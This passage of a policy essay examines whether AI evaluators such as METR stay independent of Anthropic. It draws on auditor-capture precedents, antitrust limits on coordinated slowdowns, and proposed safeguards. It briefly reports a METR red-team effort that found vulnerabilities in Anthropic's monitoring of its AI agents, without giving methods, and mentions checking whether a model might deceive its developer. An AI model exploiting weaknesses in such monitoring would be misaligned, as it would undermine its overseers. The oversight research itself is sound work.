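The personal ties are easier to confirm. Holden Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which funded the research center that METR grew out of. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Fortune (2025) confirmed that he joined Anthropic in January 2025. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have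 to withdraw from an audit.

METR has still published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticized a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence, partly because of the small sample. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. These reviews are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does, though a friendly evaluator might criticize methods more readily than it would call a product unsafe.

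METR has also described how its dependence on companies affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR needs strong working relationships with developers and that this influenced the process. METR let companies leave the project silently and objected to relatively few of the redactions they wanted. Only three of the evaluations METR lists had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese models whose weights anyone could download.

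In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask for redactions in a few areas, such as customer data and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish their results.

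These terms answer part of the criticism about independence, but not SE Gyges's point that six people from an organization of about 35 can't watch a company with thousands of employees. Anthropic could also withdraw the access. In September it declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). Whatever the reason, the decision shows that an evaluator without a legal right of access depends on the company's goodwill.

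Karpf compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He blamed the lack of government enforcement, but federal law already required Enron to have its accounts audited. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. METR has no such fees at stake, but an auditor under the Illinois law would, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

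Karpf also worried that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's employees, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much would apply for jobs there. An evaluator who hopes to join the company may hesitate to embarrass it, even if the evaluator's current employer has no financial conflict of interest.

### Permission to slow down together

Amodei wrote that companies would need to coordinate the pace of development and that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable" their discussions. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. Erickson called Amodei's sentence the strongest evidence of capture.

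But even a company that sincerely wants safety rules would need the government's help, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, has no general exception for agreements meant to protect the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it claimed, cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said such arguments should be made to Congress. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, but they can't privately agree to the same restriction.

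Sacks is right that an exemption could harm customers. Developers that met to discuss how fast to train models could also learn about one another's products and prices. The risk depends on whether their agreement covers only dangerous work and whether officials supervise it. A law that imposed the same limits directly would make most private negotiations unnecessary.

### How to tell concern from self-interest

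A developer that fears a catastrophe will hire safety staff early, warn the public and ask the government to impose similar precautions on its competitors, but a developer that wants to burden its competitors may do the same. One person can also have both motives, and may find it easy to believe that the safest policy is the one that helps his company. Albergotti judged from long experience of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but even if he is right, sincere people can ask for bad rules.

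Nathan Calvin of Encode and Amodei argued publicly about Anthropic's record after its draft bill leaked. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post in the thezvi newsletter, lists their competing examples. Calvin's included huge computing deals, the dropped pledge to pause, and the draft bill itself. Amodei's included the endorsement of SB 53, aggressive filters on biology questions, the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Defense Department, and a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his examples.

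Either motive could explain many of these examples. Anthropic supports limits on exports of AI chips to China, which could reduce a security risk but would also hold back competitors. Calvin's computing deals could come from greed or from the belief that a careful company must stay at the frontier to have any influence. The filters are more informative because they turn away some legitimate customers without burdening competitors. The stock contribution is also expensive, though it may help Anthropic's reputation as it prepares to go public.

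Better tests involve decisions for which the two motives predict different conduct:

| Decision | A company seeking an advantage would | A company worried about safety would | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to exempt small developers | Resist the exemption | Accept it unless their models are dangerous | OpenAI and Anthropic accepted revenue tests |
| Whether to support rules that mainly bind leaders | Avoid them or offer only words | Lobby for a specific bill | Amodei proposed such rules in November; he has yet to back a specific bill |
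| Whether to seek protection from lawsuits | Ask for it in return for regulation | Remain liable for careless conduct | OpenAI backed a shield in April; Amodei later rejected one |
| What to do after an evaluator's criticism | Restrict the evaluator's access | Keep or widen it | Anthropic gave METR more access |
| What to do when a weaker federal law threatens a stricter state law | Accept the weaker law if it costs less | Defend the stricter protections | Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state rules |

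These tests can mislead. A company may accept an exemption because lawmakers insist on it, or oppose a safety rule because it expects the rule to fail. Anthropic's October draft could have reflected fear of how the Trump administration would use its power. The most informative evidence would be a company spending heavily to support a bill that would slow its own models more than its competitors', and continuing after the bill looked likely to pass, since promising to support a bill with no chance reveals very little.

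### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Companies should not pay their auditors directly.** The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested a different system in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). For a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

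Anthropic suggested to Newsom a state-run fund for auditors, which resembles part of that system. But the experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of a central fund. It is also easier for a second inspector to measure smoke from the same chimney than for a second evaluator to check a judgment about whether an AI model might deceive its developer.

After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect accounting firms and barred the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux looked at auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. It found that auditors in countries that allowed the board's inspections reported serious problems more often than those in countries that blocked them. This supports the FRONTIER Act's plan to license verifiers and revoke the licenses of unreliable ones, provided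 the government has enough experts to judge the verifiers' work.

A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed might reduce the temptation to favor a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a waiting period could discourage good people from becoming evaluators, since AI safety is a small field and developers offer many of its jobs.

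Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for placing evaluators inside companies. But when David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis, he found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks. One told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Legal authority evidently doesn't guarantee independence, which weakens Karpf's claim that government backing is what makes embedded supervision work. Rotating evaluators regularly might help, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

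Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent sources of funding, stronger ethics rules and better access for public interest groups. They based this advice on the problems their interviewees described and didn't test whether the measures work. Electricity regulation offers some support. Many American states fund an office to represent households when utilities ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators tended to allow utilities lower profits where such an office existed. A similar office for AI could challenge developers' technical claims, but it would have to compete with the developers for staff.

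R Street would rather let private organizations compete to set rules than have the government regulate. It argues that an organization offering unreliable assurances would lose its reputation and its customers, and it cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as models. The rating agencies' record weakens this argument. The companies that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could shop around, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Insurers have a better incentive because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they couldn't cover the worst disasters that the AI laws address, so they would have little reason to price those risks correctly.

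The government could supervise any agreement between competitors. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used a provision of the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust lawsuits. A similar arrangement for AI could restrict discussions to named safety issues, require an official at every meeting and expire after a fixed period. The precedent is limited because those companies were trying to increase the supply of equipment hospitals needed, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to slow the supply of their products.
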